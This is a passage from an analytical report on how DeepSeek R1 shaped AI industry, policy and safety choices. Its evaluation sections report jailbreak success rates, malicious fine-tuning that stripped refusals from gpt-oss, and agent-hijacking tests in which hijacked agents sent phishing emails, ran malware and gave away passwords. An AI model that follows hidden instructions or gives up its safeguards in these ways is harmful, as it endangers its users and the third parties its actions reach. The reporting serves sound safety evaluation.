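Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

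DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Those few could still have been useful, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 samples. But the accusation reveals little about R1, because Anthropic didn't release a Claude model with a long reasoning mode until February 2025, the month after R1 came out.

Hiding a model's chain of thought probably makes distillation slower and more expensive without preventing it. DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. The result may not match Claude's original reasoning, but that may hardly matter for training. VentureBeat reports experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers did just as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning.

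Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It claimed to have traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic has not published any of this evidence in a form that outsiders can check. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

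Anthropic also had a political interest in the subject. It argued that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on what companies had extracted from American models, so it was wrong to treat this progress as proof that chip controls had failed. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article that supports sanctions, admits that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one Chinese company. Anthropic added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so controls limit it too. But a company that distills also needs less computing to reach a given level, which makes the chips it already has more valuable.

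The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that organizations based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information, according to Asia Times. Kratsios conceded that the resulting models did not fully match the originals' performance. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defenses and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable.

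The memo stated policy and announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously backed a bill that would require the government to publish a list of offenders and allow the president to freeze their property. In June, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

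Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the accusation groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, particularly its open-source models.

Some critics outside China thought the word "theft" went too far. A columnist in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* pointed out that nobody had broken into a server or copied any weights. He also claimed, without giving a source, that American companies routinely distill each other's models and that OpenAI had trained o1 partly on outputs from Anthropic and Google.

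He is right that distillation copies a model's behavior, not the model itself. But he compares the Chinese companies with ordinary customers who use the same "front door", and ordinary customers don't open thousands of accounts under false names. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies deliberately broke its rules, whether or not they broke a law.

O'Brien notes that American companies can also borrow from Chinese ones, as when the maker of the coding tool Cursor built a product on a Moonshot model. That case is different because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on.

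Stopping distillation will be hard. Kyle Chan of Brookings told O'Brien that separating it from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". American companies could catch more of it by sharing information, but according to Just Security they share little because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows.

### From "the wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman made his remark about being on the wrong side of history in the same Reddit session of 31 January 2025, in reply to a question about publishing weights and research. He qualified it by saying that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority", Fortune reported.

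Open weights had become a higher priority for OpenAI by 31 March, when Sam Altman announced that the company would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. He said OpenAI had been thinking about this for a long time.

The Information reported in May 2023, before R1, that OpenAI was preparing to release an open-source language model. Meta's Llama was then the main competitor, but OpenAI's model did not appear. Industry insiders gave Fortune (2025) two other reasons for OpenAI to release an open model: business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its lead shrank. R1 had helped shrink that lead. It probably led OpenAI to act on its earlier idea, though customers might eventually have persuaded the company anyway.

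Altman then postponed the release twice. In June he moved it to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July he postponed it again, without giving a new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back."

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, after at most 25 days of extra testing. The delay was short, but OpenAI accepted it even though it wanted to release the models partly because of competition. This counts against the idea that R1 simply made OpenAI hurry.

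The smaller model performed about as well as o3-mini on common tests and needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration of it running on a phone. OpenAI compared the larger model with o4-mini, which it had released in April. OpenAI was therefore giving away models roughly equivalent to those it had been selling four to six months earlier. Two days later, it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

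Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its whole chain of thought. OpenAI said it had not trained that text to look acceptable, giving the same reason it had given for o1, and advised developers not to show it directly to users. So OpenAI published the raw reasoning of its weaker models but kept hiding that of its best ones, which rivals had more incentive to copy.

### Training the model to do harm

An attacker can train an open-weight model to be more dangerous than the released version, so OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace tried this themselves before the release. They called the method malicious fine-tuning.

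They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in two fields:

- In biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats.
- In cybersecurity, they had it practice hacking challenges in a programming environment.

The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 and with other open-weight models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below the level OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss may have been slightly ahead of existing open-weight models, but the researchers thought it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

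This was a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions. The researchers had OpenAI's own training tools and expertise, which few attackers could match. But the result describes what was possible in August 2025, and the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. An attacker in 2027 may have better training methods or a stronger model to write the training data. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model, though it had outside experts review the method.

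R1 and its successors also affected the comparison. Some of the open-weight models in it were Chinese, including an updated R1. The same test results would have been more worrying if the open models in the comparison had been weaker.

### Meta moves the other way

Meta had been the leading American publisher of open weights since it released the first Llama models in 2023. Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that Meta could afford to release its models openly because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. Two days after the market fall, he told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it ought to be American. He said the news about DeepSeek had only strengthened Meta's conviction that it was doing the right thing.

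By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was less sure about releasing Meta's models openly than he had been six months earlier. He wrote in a public letter that "superintelligence", AI much more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The same day, he told investors that some models were becoming too large for most people to run and that publishing them might mainly help competitors.

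Meta then released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Axios reported the launch in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Wang had joined Meta in the summer of 2025 to lead its new superintelligence lab, after developers responded poorly to Llama 4.

Zuckerberg's safety argument may be sincere, but the concern about competitors had become more pressing since R1. DeepSeek had used Llama models for two of its six distilled versions of R1, so Meta had already seen a rival build on its work. A company that is behind also gains more from openness than one that hopes to lead, because free weights attract developers who would otherwise choose a better model. That would explain why DeepSeek released its models openly and why Meta stopped doing so when its ambitions grew. It explains gpt-oss less well, since OpenAI was near the front when it released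 that model, though it deliberately chose one weaker than its best.

In August 2026 Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026), and Zuckerberg called for the US to lower its barriers to open models. By then Meta and OpenAI were both publishing the weights of some models and withholding those of others.

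Developers also gave patriotic reasons for publishing weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values", and Altman said when he released gpt-oss that he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. He had announced the model almost four months before the plan, so the plan gave him a justification for a decision he had already made. R1 is a more likely source of the patriotic argument, since American companies feared the rest of the world would build on it.

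### Why openness can raise or lower risk

Publishing weights lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. They can repeat a safety test, look inside the model for the causes of its behavior, or run it without sending private data to anyone. American government testers, for example, could run R1 on their own machines to measure how readily it answered malicious requests. Researchers studying a closed model depend on the developer for access, and the developer may change the model before anyone can repeat their experiments.

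The same access lets people change the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Somebody else could use similar training to remove a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

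The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix flaws, but it cannot do so for copies of published weights. Anthropic worries about distillation for a similar reason. It thinks a model that a rival distills from Claude is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that publishing the distilled model's weights would put dangerous abilities beyond any government's control.

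Showing a model's reasoning helps users find mistakes and lets outside researchers look for signs of deception, but it also gives rivals training data, and the reasoning may contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. Hiding the reasoning avoids some of these problems, but then only the developer can check it. If competition pushes developers to publish more, the result may therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on what they publish and how capable the model is.

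For weak models, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for new dangers. That judgment becomes harder to defend as models improve, because removing a model's safeguards matters only if the model is capable of something dangerous.

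Comparing each new model with the open ones already available can also hide a growing risk. Suppose every release is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases an attacker has a model 63% more useful than the one at the start, and the developers cannot recall any of the models they released.

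## How did Chinese companies and the Chinese government respond?

R1 changed what several Chinese companies did with their models. Baidu gave up a policy it had defended in public, and Moonshot AI began publishing the weights of its best models. It's harder to find a government policy that R1 caused, because Beijing was already trying to spread AI through the economy. DeepSeek reportedly felt pressure to hurry, but took 15 months to release its next major model.

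Chinese companies had an earlier warning in May 2024, when DeepSeek priced its V2 model so low that Alibaba and Baidu cut some of their own prices by more than 95%. That July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that Chinese innovation lacked confidence, not capital. R1 probably raised that confidence, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Rival models and open weights

The first Chinese releases after R1 came too soon to be reactions to it. Moonshot announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same day as R1, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Doubao 1.5 Pro two days later. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday. The unusual timing suggests haste, but Alibaba compared the model with V3, not R1, so it may have been preparing a response to V3, which DeepSeek had released in December.

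In March Alibaba published QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, and claimed it performed about as well as R1. Alibaba had released a preview two months before R1.

Some competitors adopted R1 even though they had models of their own. In February Tencent began testing it in the search function of WeChat, China's main messaging app, and Baidu added it to its search engine.

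R1's effect on open-weight publishing varied from company to company.

| Company | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Published Qwen weights from 2023 | Continued, with QwQ-32B and Qwen3 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | Published smaller models from 2023 | Published its leading model, GLM-4.5, in July 2025 |
| MiniMax | Published a large model days before R1 | Continued |
| Moonshot | Kept its main Kimi models private | Published Kimi K2 in July 2025 |
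| Baidu | Argued for closed models | Published Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 |

The evidence that DeepSeek influenced a company's decision to open its models is strongest for Baidu. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had predicted in 2024 that open models would fall further behind. In February 2025 he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing a top model helps adoption. Moonshot's shift to open models is consistent with the same influence, but the company made no such statement. Alibaba and MiniMax were already releasing open models before R1.

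Most Chinese laboratories were publishing their model weights by 2026, a trend that The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* describes as gaining speed since R1. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed. They were still among the most widely used Chinese models in 2026, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, so a Chinese company could do well without publishing its weights as DeepSeek did.

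Foreign demand gave them a good reason to continue. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI, the government's AI testing center.

### DeepSeek's successor to R1

Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported on 25 February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release a model called R2 in early May but now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek never released an R2.

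DeepSeek released smaller improvements in 2025: an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.1 could answer with or without a long chain of thought, which made a separate reasoning model less necessary. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the finished versions in July and August. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.

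In August 2025, the Financial Times, again citing unnamed sources, offered one explanation for the wait. Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the training runs kept failing even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. If this is right, the Chinese government's push for independence from Nvidia delayed a company it wanted to succeed. The Information had earlier reported that Liang wasn't satisfied with the new model's performance, which may or may not be related.

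A later Financial Times report, relayed by the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, describes DeepSeek as an exception among leading Chinese developers. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to get Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek trained in China on chips it had stockpiled before the American bans. A team of Huawei engineers was working at DeepSeek's headquarters on the next generation of Chinese chips.

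Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, adopted V4 after its release, which shows that Chinese chips can run the model. Running it is easier than training it because a small group of chips is enough to answer a user's question. DeepSeek may come to depend more on Huawei, since Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek planned a data center in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

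V4 still trailed the best American models. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind them and performed similarly to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI's method treats models like students taking the same exam. It assumes that:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

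Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can choose which public tests to report, and questions from those tests can leak into its training data.

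CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. The eight-month gap is only roughly comparable to R1's gap of a little over four months, because the first comes from test scores and the second from release dates.

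### What the Chinese government did

Reports about Beijing's response mix published policy with claims from people whom journalists don't name.

| Action | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Premier Li Qiang's meeting with Liang and other experts | 20 January 2025 | State media |
| Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders | 17 February 2025 | State media |
| Travel limits on DeepSeek staff | March 2025 | Unnamed sources |
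| Pressure to use Huawei chips | August 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| National targets for AI adoption | August 2025 | Official text |
| Talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models | July 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Draft export controls on AI | October 2026 | Official text |

Li Qiang invited Liang to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. The meeting took place on the day of R1's release, so officials must have chosen him for DeepSeek's earlier work. Xi's meeting came after the market shock, and R1 may well be why Liang was invited. But Xi called it to reassure private companies in general after years of tighter regulation, and state media did not list Liang among the six executives who spoke.

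The policy of promoting AI adoption was also older than R1. In March 2024, Li Qiang announced "AI Plus," a program to expand the use of AI throughout the economy. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. R1 made the program easier to carry out because local governments and hospitals could run a good Chinese model on their own machines. The People's Liberation Army was using DeepSeek's chatbot in its hospitals by March 2025.

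Reported travel limits suggest that officials also came to see DeepSeek as something to protect. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding passports. The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. No published order confirms either report, but they are more believable because two newsrooms described similar restrictions within weeks of each other.

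### Export controls on Chinese AI

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the discussions, but DeepSeek reportedly did not, according to Aliyeva in *China limits overseas AI access*. One source told Reuters that officials had suggested treating the theft or leak of a model as a national security offense.

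The ministry published a proposal in October to restrict exports of core technology for some AI models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restrictions would apply to models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and computing clusters. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

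The proposed export controls have large exceptions. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a connection to their own software. dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) adds that exports involving open-source technology would get simplified licensing. V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the size threshold, though it might still be covered because of its ranking. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that within days, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for overseas use.

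The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Those aims only partly explain the draft, since misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models and the draft would make them easy to export. Its main effect would be to let the government see what is leaving the country and refuse permission later.

R1 contributed by making Chinese models popular enough abroad to be worth controlling, but the more immediate influence probably came from the United States. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and later eased the limits on Fable. According to Outlook India, Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Beijing also had a precedent from 2020, when it put algorithms on its export-control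 list during the first dispute over TikTok.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, expected the problem to get harder. According to The News International, he thought some models would eventually be dangerous and that Beijing would have to deal with this.

### What DeepSeek published about R1's safety

DeepSeek released R1 with no separate safety report. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* briefly described training for harmlessness, in which another model judged both the reasoning and the final answer. It gave no results for dangerous requests or jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The only measured effect of the safety training was a lower score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, because R1 had started refusing some of the questions.

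The revised paper describes the training better. DeepSeek built the harmlessness judge from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, by Guo and colleagues, added a safety report after comments from referees. DeepSeek tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o, and said a filter raised it to a superior level. The filter checks for risky keywords and then uses V3 to assess the conversation.

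The filter runs only on DeepSeek's own service, so people who download R1 have to build their own. When DeepSeek tested the model without the filter, it found that jailbreaks made unsafe answers much more common. The company also conceded that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable, such as plans for making explosives, and that outsiders could remove its safety training. DeepSeek was frank about these risks, but people had already been downloading the model for eight months.

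### Independent tests of R1

The best-known early test came on 31 January 2025 from Cisco, the American networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests, and searched automatically for a jailbreak for each. A program and human reviewers then checked whether the model had complied.

| Model | Prompts with a successful jailbreak |
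|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

News reports concentrated on the 100%. SecurityWeek contrasted it with 26% for o1, though it also mentioned that other models had reached 96%. With 50 prompts, the two-prompt difference between R1 and Meta's Llama could easily be chance, but chance can't explain the 37-prompt difference between R1 and o1-preview. The test measured whether a model agreed to help, not whether the help would have been useful to a criminal.

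Cisco's results don't support its suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, might have damaged R1's safety. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning heavily for o1-preview, which resisted the attacks best, and Llama, which isn't a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into making R1 refuse harmful requests. Cisco sells a product that protects AI models from such attacks, and its article recommended that companies buy outside protection.

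CAISI's first evaluation, from September 2025, was much broader, comparing R1, its May update and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Jailbreaks worked on R1's update far more often than on the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent will read while doing a task for its user. Agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

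CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as the American models did.

The test design somewhat disadvantaged DeepSeek. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so DeepSeek's filter was not used. This is a fair test of R1 for a company that installs it itself, but not of DeepSeek's app. R1 was also eight months old, while GPT-5 had just come out.

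The American government's interest was obvious. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His comments are a reason to be careful with CAISI's summary, but not to ignore its numbers. Cisco, CAISI and DeepSeek had different interests, and all found that R1 without a filter was easy to jailbreak.

### Tests of V4

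CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only the model's ability and cost. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused plainly harmful requests but that its safeguards failed almost completely against known methods of bypassing them. The three work for FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that looks for such weaknesses, and they don't state how many requests they tried.

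A July 2026 comparison also put V4 Pro behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on safety. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) attributes the weaker results partly to the models' visible reasoning, which can contain dangerous details. Ubicloud is a cloud company that commissioned the study from a security firm, so both had a commercial interest in the subject. The study is still useful because it included Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, which also did worse than Claude. Some of the safety gap people attribute to China may therefore be a gap between open and closed models.

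Chinese developers' safeguards also differ. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that month, Z.ai's open-weight model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests even when testers used a jailbreak. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it appeared more resistant than the other Chinese models in the comparison, including V4 Pro. Chinese competition therefore didn't prevent Z.ai from improving its safeguards.

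GLM-5.2 was still far from safe. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused when testers asked it to turn software flaws into working attacks. CAISI tested the American models with their extra filters on and the Chinese models without any, as a user would run them at home.

### Chinese rules and promises

The Chinese government regulated AI more strictly than the American government both before and after R1. Since August 2023, companies offering a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. This system is formally stronger than voluntary American testing, but much of it concerns politics, public order and personal data, and a model that would help with a cyberattack can still pass.

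Chinese officials have paid increasing attention to more extreme dangers. A government-backed standards committee published an AI safety framework in September 2024, and a second version a year later covered loss of control and open-source risks in more detail. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the risks and respond to emergencies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese developers don't have to follow either framework.

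Chinese companies had also made safety promises before R1. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 others signed commitments, organized by an industry association, to test their models by trying to make them misbehave and to be more open about safety. American and European companies, along with Zhipu, had made similar promises in Seoul that May. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with no safety test results.

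DeepSeek may have done more safety testing than it published. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company had evaluated its models for "frontier risks" such as self-replication and help with cyberattacks, but outsiders can't assess those tests without seeing them. In November Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher and one of the few employees to speak publicly after R1, said at a government-organized conference that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said AI companies should warn people about job losses, but he made no commitments on DeepSeek's behalf.

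China has presented itself abroad as the country that wants to cooperate on AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also published a plan for global AI governance that called for shared safety standards and help for poorer countries. This policy predates R1, since China had launched a similar initiative in October 2023, but R1 made the offer more attractive because China could now give other governments a good model as well as a say in AI governance. The proposals would also increase China's influence, and they contain no binding limit on what Chinese developers may train or release.

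## Did one shock move these choices together?

If R1 made several risky choices more likely at the same time, it did more harm than anyone would find by studying each choice separately, because safeguards often back each other up. Government testers may still catch a dangerous model when a company cuts its testing short, and careful companies can partly make up for weak government rules. The public loses both protections if companies and governments become less careful in the same year.

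### What a common cause does to the odds

The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates. Suppose a developer has a 0.3 probability of shortening its safety tests next year, and a government has a 0.3 probability of refusing a joint limit. If the two choices are independent, the probability of both is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Now suppose there is a 0.5 probability of a competitive shock. If the shock happens, each choice has a probability of 0.5, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of each choice is still 0.3, but the probability of both has risen:

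(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.13

The gap widens with a third choice of the same kind.

| Outcome | Independent choices | Choices that share a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two choices | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| All of three choices | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| None of three choices | 0.343 | 0.427 |

The shared shock makes risky choices bunch together, so more years have none and more years have all three. The average is 0.9 out of three with or without the shock. Bunching is bad if three failures in one year do more than three times the damage of one.

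Whether one shock moved these choices together also matters to forecasters who multiply probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplied six probabilities to reach roughly a 5% chance that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from humanity. He later raised the figure to more than 10%. He estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, but warned that people may not adjust enough for this and may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. In the invented example, seeing one risky choice makes it more likely that the shock has happened, so the probability of the other rises from 0.3 to 0.43. A forecaster who kept using 0.3 would underestimate the joint risk by almost a third.

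The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used reasoning of this kind to infer causes from coincidences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes his example of a theater troupe whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same nights. In the encyclopedia's numbers, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the 2.9% expected if their illnesses were independent. The illnesses coincide because the two actors eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share bad food.

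Reichenbach's principle applies to a pattern over many nights. It can't establish that the actors ate bad food on a particular night, although with these numbers the probability is 88% when both are ill. R1 is different because the shock is known to have happened, but it is uncertain whether it made the later choices more likely.

### Three explanations

**R1 was a common cause of several risky choices.** Many decisions about AI depend on how long people think the United States has before China catches up. A comfortable lead gives companies time to test and legislators time to regulate. R1 shortened many people's estimates of that lead in the same week. It could have made caution seem riskier to people who never spoke to each other and never mentioned DeepSeek in an official document. Its effect on any one decision might have been too small to notice, even if its combined effect was large.

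Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, warned of this almost immediately. In early February 2025, while presenting a report on AI risks by 96 experts, he said DeepSeek's model had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. DESIblitz's *We're building systems that are becoming superhuman* also quotes him as saying that "when you're in an arms race, ethics and safety tend to get sidelined."

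Bengio's reasoning is plausible, but he was speaking less than three weeks after R1's release, too early to have seen much of its effect on safety. He had also given R1 much less weight in his introductory note to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). There he treated OpenAI's o3, announced in December, as the important new development and mentioned R1 as evidence that researchers were making such models cheaper to use.

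Other safety researchers worried more about the spread of capable models than about racing. *AI Safety Newsletter 47*, published that February by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, concluded that China would have very capable models and that any safety strategy would have to account for this. It also pointed out that nobody can track misuse of an open-weight model the way Google had tracked state-backed hackers using Gemini.

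Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) have since made a more detailed case against racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. They expect a race to encourage each side to cut back on safety. But they don't think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right about China, Americans who hurried because of R1 may have been responding to a race that China hadn't joined.

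**R1 changed only a few decisions.** On this view, R1 mattered where it gave people a direct alternative to what they already had. ChatGPT users could compare o3-mini's hidden reasoning with R1's visible reasoning, and Baidu could see how quickly developers adopted a model they could download. Decisions about treaties or federal rules had many other causes, so one model was unlikely to change them. This would explain why Altman credited R1 with one product change and why so many government documents don't mention DeepSeek.

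**People mainly used R1 to justify policies they already favored.** They cited it to argue both for fewer rules and for new legislation, and both for tightening chip controls and for abandoning them. Since people on opposing sides all used it as support, R1 probably didn't change many minds. They may still have been sincere, because someone who has believed for years that regulation helps China can see R1 as proof.

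A justification can still affect a decision. If a bill is two votes short and a vivid example persuades two legislators, the example has changed the outcome, even though the sponsor wanted the bill all along. This makes it hard to separate justification from causation in close decisions. The three explanations could also all be right, each about different decisions.

### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish them:

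1. Did the decision come after the shock of 24–27 January 2025?
2. Did the person or organization making it cite DeepSeek?
3. Did it depart from an earlier plan or policy?
4. Did it raise or lower risk?

If R1 was a common cause of risky choices, we would expect several decisions that came after the shock, broke with earlier plans and raised risk. If R1 was mainly a justification for them, people would have cited DeepSeek while doing what they had already planned.

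| Decision | After the shock? | Cited DeepSeek? | Departed from earlier plan? | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | No | Only afterward | No | Raised |
| Launch of o3-mini, January 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No | No clear change |
| Government bans on using DeepSeek, from January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lowered |
| Fuller view of OpenAI's reasoning, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
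| US refusal to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025 | Yes | No | Unknown | Barely raised |
| Shorter safety tests at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Partly | No | No, the trend was older | Probably raised |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Could raise it later |
| License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed |
| Baidu's release of Ernie 4.5 weights, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
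| OpenAI's release of gpt-oss weights, August 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Mixed |
| Permission for H200 sales, from December 2025 | Yes | Not in the rule | Yes | Disputed |
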